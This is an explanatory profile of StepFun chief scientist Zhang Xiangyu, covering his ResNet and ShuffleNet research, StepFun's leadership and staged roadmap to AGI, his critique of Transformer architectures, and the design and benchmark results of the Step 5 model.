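# Zhang Xiangyu, StepFun and the multimodal route to AGI

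## Who is Zhang Xiangyu, and how did he become StepFun's chief scientist?

Zhang Xiangyu (张祥雨) is a Chinese computer scientist and the chief scientist of StepFun (阶跃星辰), a Shanghai company that trains large AI models. He is best known for a 2015 paper he wrote with three colleagues at Microsoft Research on residual networks, or ResNet, which made it practical to train very deep neural networks. StepFun's leaders say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

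People listen to those views largely because of ResNet. Kaiming He, the paper's first author and now a professor at MIT, writes on a personal page that it is the most-cited paper of the twenty-first century, citing an article in *Nature*, and that virtually all generative AI models now use its central idea. Much of what Zhang says about AGI concerns architecture, that is, how to build a model and what extra layers can do for it. Zhang has a long record in that area, though a good record in network design does not make anyone right about AGI. A bibliographic index has at least 182 papers from 2012 to 2025 listed under the name Xiangyu Zhang.

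A neural network processes its input in successive steps, called layers, and its depth is the number of layers. Each layer combines numbers using weights, which training adjusts. Large language models read and produce tokens, which are small units of text, image or sound. Most of these models are Transformers, networks in which each token draws information from other tokens. A multimodal model handles more than one kind of data, such as text, images, audio and video. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. Multimodal models are central to StepFun's strategy. Cheng's *As AI consolidates, what makes StepFun worth a RMB 5 billion raise?* reports the team's view that AGI will require models that can see, hear and understand the physical world as well as think. The company plans to reach AGI through a fixed sequence of stages.

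### ResNet

Zhang earned his bachelor's degree and doctorate at Xi'an Jiaotong University, finishing in 2017. During his doctorate he entered a joint programme at Microsoft Research Asia, where Sun Jian supervised him. The fullest account of those years is 西安交通大学's *【校友建功立业风采】张祥雨*, a profile on the university's alumni site that reprints a 2019 news article. According to the profile, Zhang leaned towards research on faces in 2013, but Sun told him to do deep learning instead. His first task was to reproduce AlexNet, the network that had revived interest in the field, which took him two months because he wrote all the low-level code himself. He then built a training framework that could spread the work over several graphics processors, which laid the groundwork for ResNet.

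By 2015 researchers had good evidence that deeper networks recognised pictures better, and they could train networks with tens of layers. But *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) showed that an ordinary network gets worse beyond a certain depth. Memorising the training pictures can't explain this, because the network's error on those pictures rises too.

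A trained 18-layer network can be extended to 34 layers without changing its predictions by adding sixteen layers that each pass on exactly what they receive. So a 34-layer network at least as good as the 18-layer one exists, but training failed to find it or anything as good. The usual explanation was that the training signal fades as it travels back through the layers, but He and colleagues checked the signals and found them healthy. Training for three times as long did not help either.

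They suspected that ordinary layers find it hard to learn to do nothing. Such a layer applies its weights and then a non-linear function, which typically turns negative numbers into zero. For a stack of these layers to reproduce its own input, the weights have to settle on values that together undo one another's effects. The remedy was to hand the input over for free. Call the input to a block of two or three layers x, and what those layers compute F(x). The block then outputs

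y = F(x) + x

The added x is the residual connection. It has no weights and takes almost no computation. If the ideal output of the block is H(x), its layers now have to learn only the difference, H(x) − x, which is the "residual" of the name. For example, if the input is 5 and the best output is 5.2, the layers need to produce 0.2. If the best output is the input itself (the identity mapping), training only has to push the weights towards zero, so that F(x) shrinks to 0 and y equals x.

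Zhang and his co-authors acknowledged that a block in a real network rarely needs to leave its input exactly unchanged. But they suspected that the best function is usually closer to copying the input than to erasing it, which would make small corrections easier to learn. Measurements on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, fitted that idea. Layers in residual networks gave weaker responses than layers in ordinary ones, and each layer changed the signal less in deeper residual networks.

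The main test used ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Zhang and his colleagues trained networks of 18 and 34 layers, with and without residual connections. At each depth, the two versions had the same number of weights. The figures are top-1 error, the share of validation pictures for which the network's first guess is wrong.

| Depth | Plain network | With residual connections |
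|---|---|---|
| 18 layers | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 layers | 28.54% | 25.03% |

In an 18-layer network, the connections speed up training but barely change the final error. In a 34-layer network, they cut the error by about three and a half percentage points, and the deeper network now does better than the shallower one instead of worse. The team went on to build a 152-layer network, and for the 2015 ImageNet contest it combined six networks of different depths into an ensemble. The ensemble took first place in classification with a top-5 error of 3.57%, the share of test pictures whose correct label was missing from its five best guesses.

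"Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition" showed that very deep networks can be trained, but not that adding layers always improves them. On CIFAR-10, a 1,202-layer network trained without difficulty and reached a training error below 0.1%, but its error on new pictures was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network. The paper attributes this to overfitting, because the larger network was too big for such a small set of pictures. Shortcuts around layers were not new, either. "Highway networks", which other researchers published the same year, had shortcuts with adjustable gates that could close, while ResNet's shortcuts have no gates and always stay open.

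The ResNet paper lists Kaiming He, Zhang Xiangyu, Ren Shaoqing and Sun Jian, in that order, and ResNet was not Zhang's invention alone. He shares the credit in his own account, in the 西安交通大学 profile. Earlier in 2015 the group had cut its ImageNet error to 4.94%, just under the 5.1% then quoted for humans. Zhang was unhappy with the result, calling it more of a gimmick that came from tuning and piling up models. He went back to GoogLeNet, Google's winning network of 2014, and concluded that it trained well because a short, direct path ran alongside its long one. He then designed what he called a fractal network, which was complicated but always kept one short path open. Kaiming He thought it too complicated and pressed for a simpler form. They guessed that the shortest path through a network determines how easily it trains, and the longest how much it can do, so they made the shortest path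 one with no layers at all. Zhang also handled the code for the contest entries.

### Megvii

Sun left Microsoft in July 2016 to become chief scientist of Megvii, a Beijing company known for face recognition, and Zhang followed after finishing his doctorate in 2017. The dblp bibliography lists both the degree and the Megvii post under *Xiangyu Zhang 0005*. By 2019 Zhang was running Megvii's base model group, more than thirty people whose job was to find network designs that the company could both publish and sell.

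The first of these designs to matter was ShuffleNet (2017), by joint first authors Zhang and Zhou Xinyu and their colleagues. It aimed to get decent accuracy on a phone with a hundredth or less of the computation that the best networks used, which was almost the reverse of ResNet's problem.

Image networks of this period relied on convolution, in which a small grid of weights, the kernel, slides across the picture. Each layer has many channels, and each channel maps where some feature appears. Although a 1×1 kernel covers a single position and only mixes the channels there, the 1×1 steps took up 93.4% of the arithmetic in each block of ResNeXt, an efficient descendant of ResNet. Zhang and colleagues therefore split the channels into groups and computed each output channel only from the channels in its own group. With g groups, that step takes 1/g as much arithmetic.

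When layers of this kind are stacked, the groups never exchange information. The shuffle fixes this by reordering the channels between layers. For example, nine channels might start in three groups, 1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 7-8-9. If these groups are the rows of a square, its columns are the new groups, 1-4-7, 2-5-8 and 3-6-9. Each group in the next layer therefore receives one channel from each of the old groups. The shuffle uses no weights or multiplication.

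The authors give formulas for the saving. For a block whose input has c channels and whose narrow middle part has m, the number of multiply-and-add operations at each position of the picture is

- ResNet: 2cm + 9m²
- ResNeXt: 2cm + 9m²/g
- ShuffleNet: 2cm/g + 9m

One of ShuffleNet's standard versions has c = 240, m = 60 and g = 3 in its first group of blocks. With those values, a ResNet block needs 28,800 + 32,400 = 61,200 operations per position, a ResNeXt block 39,600, and a ShuffleNet block 9,600 + 540 = 10,140, about a sixth of the ResNet figure. The second term falls so far because each of ShuffleNet's 3×3 kernels handles only one channel, and the channels are mixed in the 1×1 steps. The designers used the saving to add channels, because very small networks have far too few.

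In tests with eight groups, shuffling cut the standard network's ImageNet error from 37.6% to 32.4%; with three groups, it cut the error from 34.5% to 32.6%. At roughly 40 million operations per picture, ShuffleNet's error rate was 7.8 percentage points lower than that of MobileNet, Google's rival design. On a real phone-type processor, ShuffleNet ran about 13 times as fast as AlexNet at similar accuracy. The operation count had implied it would be 18 times as fast, so counting operations somewhat overstates the speed of this sort of design.

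According to a Xi'an Jiaotong University profile, Zhang got the initial idea for ShuffleNet while refereeing a paper on Xception, another network that separates the two jobs of a convolution. Zhang recommended the paper, but the other referees rejected it. The profile also reports that ShuffleNet ran face unlocking on phones from Vivo, Xiaomi and Smartisan after Apple introduced the feature in 2017. From 2018, Zhang's group moved on to automating network design. It trained one large network containing all the candidate designs, so each candidate could reuse that network's weights instead of being trained from scratch.

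ShuffleNet had kept the usual 3×3 kernels, but Zhang's team later questioned those too. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) presented RepLKNet, a network with kernels up to 31×31. Ding Xiaohan, the first author, did the work as an intern at Megvii, and Zhang was project leader and corresponding author. Transformers had by then begun to beat convolutional networks at vision, and many researchers credited attention, which lets tokens draw on one another. Ding and colleagues thought the advantage might instead come from a single Transformer layer's ability to gather information from a large area of the picture.

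Stacking small kernels also widens the view, but slowly. According to the theory they cite, the width of the effective receptive field, the area that really influences an output, is proportional to K√L, where K is the kernel size and L the number of layers. Doubling the kernel size therefore doubles the width, while doubling the number of layers adds only about 41%. It would take (31/3)², or about 107, layers of 3×3 kernels to match one 31×31 layer. The measurements support this. In a 101-layer ResNet, half of the influence on the central output came from a patch covering 3.2% of the picture. That rose to just 3.9% with 152 layers, compared with 43.2% for RepLKNet.

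Enlarging the kernels from 3×3 to sizes between 13×13 and 31×31 added only 18.6% to the computation and 10.4% to the number of weights, again because each kernel handles a single channel. It raised accuracy on ImageNet by about one point and the score on ADE20K, a test in which the network labels every pixel, by about three. Against Swin, a leading vision Transformer of similar size, RepLKNet scored 84.8% to 84.5% on ImageNet and ran 43% faster. With bigger models and more training data, Swin led by 87.3% to 86.6%. Zhang and his co-authors said they did not know whether better tuning would close the gap or whether convolution has some deeper weakness at scale.

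RepLKNet still relied heavily on residual connections. Removing them from a small network with 13×13 kernels cut accuracy from 72.5% to 54.0%. But Zhang and Sun, two of ResNet's four authors, were now arguing that depth is a poor way to get a wide view, and the paper cites work suggesting that ResNets behave like collections of much shallower networks. Zhang has continued to doubt the value of depth, most recently in the case of StepFun's own Step 5 model in December 2026.

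### StepFun

Tech Buzz China's *JIANG Daxin (姜大昕)* (2026) records that Jiang Daxin, StepFun's chief executive, took a doctorate at the State University of New York at Buffalo, taught in Singapore, and joined Microsoft Research Asia in 2007. He worked on the Bing search engine and the Cortana assistant, and rose to corporate vice president. 虎嗅网's *阶跃星辰* (2026), a history of the company on a Chinese business site, repeats the Chinese press's usual account of his exit: early in 2023 Jiang sent Microsoft a ten-page technical paper urging it to build its own large model, Microsoft preferred to keep backing OpenAI, and Jiang left to build one himself. StepFun was founded in April 2023.

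The first recruits came mostly from places where Jiang or his allies had worked. Jiao Binxing, who had led the core search team at Bing, took charge of data. Zhu Yibo took charge of computing systems; Tech Buzz China's *ZHU Yibo (朱亦博)* (2026) lists earlier jobs at Microsoft Research, ByteDance (as director of AI infrastructure) and, briefly, Google Cloud. Zhang led algorithms, and most of the core algorithm team had, like him, come from Megvii. Yin Qi, who co-founded Megvii in 2011, connected the two companies. 虎嗅网 reports that he helped plan StepFun's strategy and hiring from the start without holding any post there.

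StepFun found it harder to raise money than to recruit people. Investors had already committed much of their capital to earlier start-ups, and Cheng says the first round relied on the founders' personal networks. Early employees worked out of a WeWork and accepted lower salaries, with share options to make up the difference. 虎嗅网 reports that they were drawn by Jiang himself, the company's graphics processors and Zhang. An engineer who joined in December 2023 recalled a friend's pitch: "The company has the cards, and Zhang Xiangyu is there too." At the large internet firm where this engineer had worked, getting a few thousand graphics processors together for one project could take months of negotiation between departments, while StepFun had already built its own machine room. According to the history, Zhang's name as a ResNet author was enough to make a group of engineers want to work for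 him. That account rests on a few people's memories, but it fits the make-up of the team. The friend's remark also places Zhang at StepFun by the end of 2023.

Jiang set StepFun's direction for its first three years. That changed, at least on paper, on 26 January 2026, when StepFun announced Yin as chairman. Yin also chairs Qianli Technology, which makes driving systems for cars. Gasgoo's *Personnel Changes* says the new chairman sets "overall strategy and technical direction" and forms the core management team with Jiang, Zhang and Zhu, who is chief technology officer. A June 2026 news report by 凤凰网科技, *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元*, describes the post in nearly the same words. The November history in 虎嗅网 divides the work differently. It says Jiang still runs research and daily operations, while Yin handles the pace of strategy, fundraising and the business of putting models into devices, which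 now includes StepFun's own phone.

So the accounts disagree about who makes the final decisions on technical direction. Yin probably makes the major strategic decisions and Jiang decides how the research is done, since Yin's visible moves in 2026 were the phone, two very large funding rounds and a Hong Kong share listing. The technical roadmap is Jiang's and predates Yin's chairmanship. StepFun suspended the listing soon after 24 November, when China's anti-corruption agency announced an investigation of Shanghai's party chief, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026).

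Zhang is responsible for the design of the models, while Zhu handles the systems on which they train. In remarks reported in *反思“窄而深”* (郑, 2026), Zhang spoke to students and staff at Tsinghua University about Step 5 as one of the people who had chosen its architecture. None of these accounts puts him in charge of products, money or the company's timetable, and Jiang and Yin speak for StepFun on those subjects.

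## What stages do StepFun's leaders say lead to AGI?

StepFun's leaders describe the stages toward AGI in two ways. The first is by what models can handle, from a single kind of data up to a working model of the world. The second is by how models learn, first by imitating data, then by trial and reward, and finally by finding laws that nobody has yet written down. Jiang Daxin, the chief executive, made most of the public statements about both.

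A model can be advanced in one scheme but not the other. For example, a text-only model may have learned to reason by trial and reward, while a video generator may have learned purely by imitation. Jiang mentioned both kinds of progress at a StepFun event in February 2025, saying the company's models ranged from language to multimodal and from imitation to reinforcement learning (环球网, *阶跃星辰姜大昕:智能终端Agent将开启AI新纪元*).

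### The modality roadmap

Cheng, writing in early 2026, lists five stages: single-modality models, which handle one kind of data, then multimodal models, unified understanding and generation, world models and finally AGI. (The article prints "AI" for the last stage, presumably by mistake.) Jiang said the sequence was fixed. In November 2026 虎嗅网 reported that it had stayed the same since StepFun's founding, though that version ends at the world model. The outlet also reported that under Yin Qi the company's emphasis has moved from the technical route to making a business of it.

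A text-only model can learn a lot about the world from what people have written, but Jiang argued in September 2024 that a model combining sight, sound and text can simulate the physical world better because that world is itself multimodal. StepFun favours "native" multimodality, which usually means training one model on several kinds of data from the start instead of attaching a vision system to a finished language model. Jiang said in May 2025 that few Chinese companies covered every modality and held to the native approach.

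At the multimodal stage, one model may interpret pictures while another produces them. Unified understanding and generation means using one model for both. According to *StepAI Announces Key AI Model Developments* (Zhang Xinyue, 2025), Jiang said in May 2025 that this would make generated images meaningful and relevant to their context. Suppose a user uploads the kitchen photograph and asks how the room will look if the milk boils over. To draw the right picture, the model has to recognise the pan and account for what boiling milk does. Jiang called combining understanding and generation crucial to building a world model.

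Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, define world models as internal simulators that learn the structure and dynamics of an environment. If s is the present situation and a is an action, a world model of the kind an agent could use estimates

P(s′ | s, a)

which is the probability of each situation s′ that might come next. In the kitchen, turning down the heat and walking away should lead to different predictions. An agent with a good world model can compare actions before it takes any of them, so it has less to learn from real accidents.

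This helps explain why the roadmap puts the unified stage before the world model. To predict the next scene, a model has to understand the present one and generate what follows. But a world model need not produce realistic pictures, since it can predict that the milk will boil over without drawing every bubble. The unified stage may therefore be useful for reaching a world model but not necessary.

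Jiang's account of the last step is less detailed. In May 2025 he said he was confident that StepFun could combine visual, spatial and other forms of intelligence, and that this would "ultimately lead to AGI". He seems to treat AGI as a combination of abilities, whereas it is usually defined by how much intellectual work an AI can do. A simulator can predict the result of an action, but it doesn't choose a goal or work through a long plan. Those abilities depend more on how a model learns.

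### Simulating, exploring and inducing

Jiang described the learning scheme at Alibaba's Apsara conference in September 2024, a week after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. According to Geopolitechs' transcript, *A conversation between 5 founders of leading Chinese AI startups*, he said StepFun had "always believed" in three phases: simulating the world, exploring it and summarising it. "Summarising" here means induction, or drawing general laws from particular cases. Zhu Yibo, StepFun's chief technology officer, said in July 2026 that the scheme dated from early 2024.

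Simulating the world means imitating data. A language model predicts the next token in a text, and training adjusts its weights to make the actual next token more probable. Over enormous amounts of text, this gives the model fluency and broad knowledge. But the model learns what people tend to write, including their mistakes, and this training doesn't reward it for finding a better answer than the one in the data.

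The stage of exploring the world adds reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and receives a reward when they work. For example, if a model attempts a maths problem eight times, gets it right twice, and earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is 0.25. One common method compares each attempt with that average, so the two successes score 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below. Training then makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely. This requires a way to check the answer, but the model doesn't need a worked solution to copy.

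Jiang thought this had changed how models reason. He compared plain next-token prediction to System 1, psychologists' name for fast, instinctive thought, and said reinforcement learning had given o1 System 2, the slow, deliberate kind. GPT-4 could break a problem into steps but followed a single path, whereas o1 could try several and correct its own errors. Earlier systems such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, had each used reinforcement learning for one task. Jiang considered o1 a big but early step towards making the method general.

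Even a model that explores well may solve only problems that people have set and know how to check. In the inducing phase, it would find laws that were not in its training data, as a scientist might from a set of measurements. Jiang described System 2 reasoning as a foundation for this.

The examples Jiang gave in 2024 fit the scheme loosely. He matched simulating to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that joined text, images and sound; exploring to FSD V12, Tesla's driving software; and summarising to o1. But he praised o1 for its reinforcement learning, which should place it under exploring. He praised FSD V12 for turning sensor input directly into control actions, which a system could learn to do by copying human drivers rather than by exploring. He also saw breakthroughs in all three phases within a few months, so the phases can't strictly follow one another.

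In July 2026 Zhu Yibo also matched the scheme to OpenAI's five levels of AI. Zhu Jun, chief scientist of the video-generation company Shengshu AI, had listed those levels at the 2024 conference. Going only by the definitions, the closest fit would be this:

| Level | What the AI does | Closest phase |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Holds a conversation | Simulating |
| L2 | Reasons through complex problems | Exploring |
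| L3 | Acts as an agent that can change the world | Exploring |
| L4 | Discovers and creates new knowledge | Inducing |
| L5 | Coordinates and optimises whole systems | No clear match |

On this reading, o1 belongs in the exploring stage, since Zhu Jun said it had reached L2 on some specific tasks. The levels also leave out most of what distinguishes StepFun's plan, because a model could in principle reach several of them using text alone.

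Zhang does not appear to have publicly endorsed either scheme by name. As chief scientist he presumably accepts the plan in outline, but the stages come from Jiang and the company. Zhang himself has talked more about what is wrong with current architectures and training.

### Why Jiang thinks AGI needs more than language

Jiang put the case most strongly in 2024, when he called multimodal models "the only way to AGI", according to Pandaily's *StepFun Releases Three Large Models of the Step Series*. His main argument is that the world is multimodal. This is convincing if AGI has to drive a car or tidy a room. It is less convincing if AGI means doing most intellectual work, much of which reaches people as text, code or documents on a screen. Even if an AGI must eventually see, a laboratory could build a strong reasoner first and add vision later.

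Jiang's second argument, made in February 2025, is that agents need multimodality to perceive the world and understand what a user wants, and slow thinking to handle complex problems. He demonstrated an agent that talked with the user and gave reminders suited to the user's surroundings, and another that analysed financial news, picked out the sectors and shares affected, and wrote a report. The reminders depend on perception, but a text-only model could write the financial report. In May 2025 he added that phones and smart glasses matter because they collect information about the user's environment. So the argument works best for agents inside devices, which is also the business StepFun has chosen.

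Jiang also complained that Sora, OpenAI's video generator, pursued generation without understanding. At Apsara he listed Sora among the separate models that preceded GPT-4o, alongside GPT-4V for interpreting images and DALL·E for making them. A generator might show a falling glass shattering because falling glasses usually shatter in videos, yet be unable to explain why it broke. But a model can hardly predict a wide range of videos well without capturing something about how objects behave. Viewers can't easily tell from the video alone how much of this counts as understanding.

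It is also difficult to combine modalities without making the model less intelligent. The same weights have to handle every kind of data, and a picture contains much detail, such as the exact texture of a wall, that hardly matters for reasoning. Training a model to reproduce that detail can use up capacity that would otherwise go to language or mathematics.

There is some evidence that one model can both interpret and generate text, images and video. Geopolitechs' *BAAI Chairman Huang Tiejun* discusses a February 2026 *Nature* paper on Emu3, a model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Emu3 does both by predicting the next token, at close to the level of specialised models. This makes the unified stage look feasible, but the harder part of the problem is reasoning, and it's still unclear whether a unified model can reason as well as the best language models.

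### The case for language, code and agents first

The rival view is that reasoning in language and code should lead, with the other senses following. Yang Zhilin, founder of the Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI, gave a moderate version at the same 2024 conference. He said AI progresses vertically as models become more intelligent, for example at maths contests and programming, and horizontally as they handle more modalities, and that the two complement each other. He thought o1 mattered because it raised the upper limit of AI, and because reinforcement learning offered a way to keep scaling when people feared that the best internet data had run out.

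Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, also follows OpenAI's levels. TechNode's *It takes at least five years to understand any industry* (2025) reports that Zhipu's chief operating officer described a route from basic dialogue to collective intelligence. This again orders progress by what an AI can do rather than by the data it handles.

Reinforcement learning gives this view a practical advantage. At Apsara, Zhu Jun pointed out that the reward is straightforward for coding or proving theorems, but ambiguous for open-ended jobs such as driving or creative work. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a computer can easily check thousands of attempts. Rewarding each reasoning step, not just the result, is harder still because experts have to label the steps. The exploring phase of StepFun's scheme is therefore easiest to do in the areas its rivals prioritize.

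StepFun has moved in that direction too. Its *阶跃发布旗舰模型 Step 5 Preview* (2026) presents the company's September flagship as a model for programming, software engineering, professional work and finance, although the model accepts images as well as text.

Zhang replied most directly to the case for code in his December 2026 conversation at Tsinghua University. According to 郑, he said that code is one way to represent the physical world, but that he does not want to believe it is the final one. He said the human brain clearly doesn't understand the world by coding, and that he believes there must be a more fundamental representation that is also easier to learn. This is more a conviction than an argument, since a machine need not understand the world as a brain does. It also concerns where AI will end up more than where to start, so a laboratory could agree with Zhang and still use code-writing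 agents to look for the better representation.

StepFun now seems to be doing something close to that. In December 2026 it was hiring researchers to build an "embodied brain" for general-purpose robots. According to its recruitment page, it will start with physics simulation and agents that write code for robots, so that its base model learns about three-dimensional space, contact between objects and how to program controls. Meanwhile, Moonshot has reportedly moved some of its researchers partly into robotics and wants to hire people who have worked with real machines. The two approaches are closer than they were in 2024. The remaining dispute is over how much a model must learn from images and video, and at what point code and language stop being enough.

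### Which stages have a test?

The early stages of the modality roadmap are easy to check, because anyone can see what kinds of data a model accepts and produces. Even a poor multimodal model would pass this check. Unified understanding and generation has a similar minimum test, which Emu3 appears to pass. To test Jiang's reason for wanting this stage, researchers could train two models with the same data and computing power, one on both tasks and one on generation alone. If understanding helps generation, the first model should generate better pictures.

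World models are harder to judge. Chen and colleagues describe them as one of the most actively debated concepts in AI. A realistic video is weak evidence, since a model may have seen many similar ones. A better test would be to show the model a new scene, specify an action and compare its prediction with what really happens. Researchers would still have to decide what range of scenes the model must cover and how far ahead it must predict.

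In the learning scheme, researchers can measure how well a model predicts its data, but no score would mean that it had finished simulating the world. They can also measure how much reinforcement learning improves results on a given task. But AGI depends on whether that improvement carries over to other tasks, and in 2024 Zhu Jun did not yet see a clear path to that. Inducing has the most convincing test, which is whether the model can find a law that people did not know and that holds up against new observations. Even then, people would argue over how much of the discovery came from the model rather than the people guiding it. Jiang's brief description also leaves open whether a new mathematical theorem would count.

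In 2024 Jiang called a trillion parameters (learned weights) the "basic threshold" for AGI. The Star's *Chinese AI can benefit from bigger models, more data, says startup founder* (2024) reports that he expected language models to reach hundreds of trillions eventually. He offered the threshold as a requirement, so a model could pass it without being an AGI. StepFun had already announced a trillion-parameter model by then, but Step 5, its flagship of December 2026, has only about 600 billion. Either the company has dropped the threshold or it does not regard Step 5 as a candidate for AGI.

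### Safety and control

Neither Zhang nor Jiang is known for any public statement on the safety or control of AGI. StepFun has addressed AI safety as a company, mostly in connection with agents. In July 2026 it founded a research institute for agents with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute. Andrew Yao, the computer scientist who heads the Qi Zhi Institute, unveiled it with Yin Qi. ITBear's *阶跃星辰携手上海期智研究院* (2026) reports that the two organisations also published five problems for a society full of agents, including how to allocate the right to act, who bears responsibility and how to govern safety. The new institute plans to draw up a framework of standards for agents within three years. A linked StepFun programme offers researchers five years of full funding and particularly encourages work on the ethics and interpretability of agents.

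## What does Zhang think today's models lack?

Zhang's criticisms of today's models are mostly about how they reason. He wants them to do more of their reasoning inside the network and write less of it out as text, and he does not think adding layers alone will achieve this. He made his broadest claim in December 2025. A year later, after helping to design Step 5, he was more specific and more doubtful about his own approach.

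### The case against the Transformer

At Tencent's ConTech conference in December 2025, Zhang argued that the existing Transformer, which most agents run on, cannot support the next generation of agents. His claim has some support in the design, because information moves through the layers in only one direction and very long contexts are hard to use well. A model's context is everything it can draw on at once, such as its instructions, the documents it has opened and its own earlier work.

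A Transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer updates that list. If h(t, l) is the list for token t after layer l, then

h(t, l) = f( h(1, l−1), h(2, l−1), …, h(t, l−1) )

So at the 500th token, layer 10 can use layer 9's output for all 500 tokens, but not layer 60's output for the 499th, even though the later layers' outputs are the product of the most processing. A 60-layer model has 60 successive steps to compute its next token, whether its input is ten words or a whole book.

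Models get around this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new token goes back in at the bottom of the network, which gives the model another 60 steps. But choosing one token from a vocabulary of 128,000 conveys at most log₂(128,000), or about 17 bits, while the list of numbers inside the network might hold 6,000 values of 16 bits each, or 96,000 bits. Much of that is probably redundant, and later tokens can still consult the results of lower layers, but the final layer's result reaches the rest of the computation only through the token it selects.

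Long contexts cause a different problem. A Transformer's attention mechanism scores the earlier tokens and turns the scores into shares that add up to 1. Suppose that one token out of n matters, and that its score is 10 points higher than all the others. Its share is

e¹⁰ / (e¹⁰ + n − 1)

With 10,000 tokens the share is about 69%, and with a million it is about 2%. A model can compensate by learning to score the important token higher, and in this example another 4.6 points would restore the 69% share. Transformers also run many attention units side by side. The model has to distinguish important tokens more sharply as the context grows, but the arithmetic doesn't prove that long contexts are unworkable. Step 5 has a context of a million tokens, according to 爱范儿's *国产大模型再迎新进展！阶跃 Step 5 发布，智能与效率同步提升* (2026), a launch report on a Chinese technology site. That figure is the amount of text the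 model accepts, and is weak evidence of how well it uses that text.

The work agents did in 2026 counts against a strong version of Zhang's claim. In a test for 爱范儿's *阶跃 Step 5 登场，实测后我发现它专治 AI「雷霆大思考」* (2026), reviewers asked Step 5 for an animation in which a district of Guangzhou stands up and becomes a giant robot. The model fetched real street and building data, and changed its method when websites refused three of its requests. It then installed a browser testing tool and checked screenshots of its own work. It finished without human intervention in just under 37 minutes, using 83 tool calls and 62,416 output tokens, and the result passed all eight checks the reviewers had set in advance.

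Step 5 is presumably still a Transformer. Agents like it work around some of the Transformer's weaknesses by keeping their work outside the network, in files and test results they can reread. This can be clumsy, but it clearly supports long and varied jobs.

钛媒体's *实测阶跃STEP-5* describes a less flattering test, in which a reviewer asked Step 5 to build a short-video app. The model finished in about ten minutes. When the reviewer simulated 200 people liking the same video at once, the count rose correctly from 431 to 631. When 100 people each sent the same like five times, the app correctly accepted 100 requests and rejected 400. But the model's design document also specified caching and limits on heavy traffic, and the code contained neither. The app queried its database every time it loaded the feed.

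The reviewer suspected that models which use few of their parameters at a time tend to forget requirements. The cause could also be a weakness in following long plans, or training that rewarded the model for finishing quickly. A single run isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, and a model with a different architecture might have made the same mistake.

The phrase "next generation" also makes the claim hard to refute, because Zhang's supporters can say that any agent that works today belongs to the current generation. An agent that ran for months and kept learning from experience would test the claim better than one that programmed for an afternoon. For now, Transformers seem to support more capable agents than the claim suggests, though they need extra text and machinery outside the model to do so. The best evidence for Zhang would be another architecture that did the same work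 better for the same money.

### Step 5: a narrow, deep network

StepFun released Step 5 on 1 December 2026. It has about 600 billion parameters, but only about 27 billion are active, or used, for any one token. It is a "mixture of experts", which means that some of its layers contain many alternative sets of parameters, and a small router chooses a few of those sets for each token. A network does roughly two arithmetic operations per active parameter, so Step 5 needs about 54 billion operations per token, compared with 1.2 trillion if all its parameters were active. This reduces computation but not storage, since the computers running the model still have to hold all 600 billion parameters.

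In the Tsinghua conversation reported by 郑, Zhang said the designers made the network "narrow and deep" for token efficiency, meaning the same quality of reasoning from fewer tokens. In theory, a deeper network can do more implicit reasoning before it outputs anything. This might raise the limit on what it can work out internally, shorten its chain of thought and make it cheaper to run.

A network's width is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. In an ordinary Transformer, the number of weights is roughly proportional to depth × width², so a network with 40 layers and a width of 8,000 has about as many weights as one with 160 layers and a width of 4,000. The narrower network gets four times as many successive steps per token. But its layers must run one after another, so each token may take longer to produce. The design is therefore worthwhile only if the model needs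 fewer tokens or gives better answers.

Step 5 did use fewer tokens than Step 5 Preview, which StepFun had released in September, and got better results. The overall score below comes from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The other rows are for programming and office work.

| Test | Step 5 Preview | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 29 | 40 |
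| Terminal-Bench 4.1 (programming through a command line) | 33.8% | 44.4% |
| FrontierCode-AA (work on real code repositories) | 11.6% | 25.1% |
| AA-Briefcase (office work, Elo rating) | 1,421 | 1,479 |
| AutomationBench (multi-step office processes) | 51% | 65.5% |

The 58-point Elo gain is modest, equivalent on the usual Elo scale to winning about 58% of direct comparisons. Programming improved more, and on Terminal-Bench the model also used 63% fewer output tokens.

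钛媒体 ranks Step 5 fourteenth on the overall index, just ahead of Claude Haiku 5.5, and first among models known to have fewer than a trillion parameters. The second ranking excludes models whose developers keep their size secret. Step 5 is strong for its size but well short of the best models available.

Across all the tests, Step 5 produced about 38% fewer output tokens than the preview. The weighted average per task fell by 53%, and the average cost per task fell by 36%. StepFun said the cost fell mainly because the model used fewer tokens, according to EconoTimes' *StepFun Says Step 5 Scores 40, Uses 53% Fewer Output Tokens* (2026). Cost probably fell by less than output because customers also pay for the text a model reads, and an agent reads a lot.

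Step 5 also saved time. 爱范儿 gave both versions the same tools and instructions and asked for a virtual card table with cards that bend and spring back. The preview took 71 minutes and Step 5 took 14 minutes 38 seconds. For a scene with two floating islands, the time fell from 47 minutes 34 seconds to 15 minutes 38 seconds.

### Did the depth help?

Zhang told the Tsinghua audience that much of Step 5's token efficiency came from good post-training data, the examples and exercises that developers use after a model has learned to predict text. According to 郑, he said there was still no clear causal evidence that more depth directly improves token efficiency, and that adding layers had not really solved multi-step reasoning. This is a notable admission because Zhang helped choose the design and is best known for ResNet.

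The comparison with the preview supports him. StepFun gave the same sizes for Step 5 Preview, 600 billion parameters with 27 billion active. If the two versions also share an architecture, which seems likely, they are equally deep, and depth can't explain why one uses half as many tokens per task. Further training is a much better explanation.

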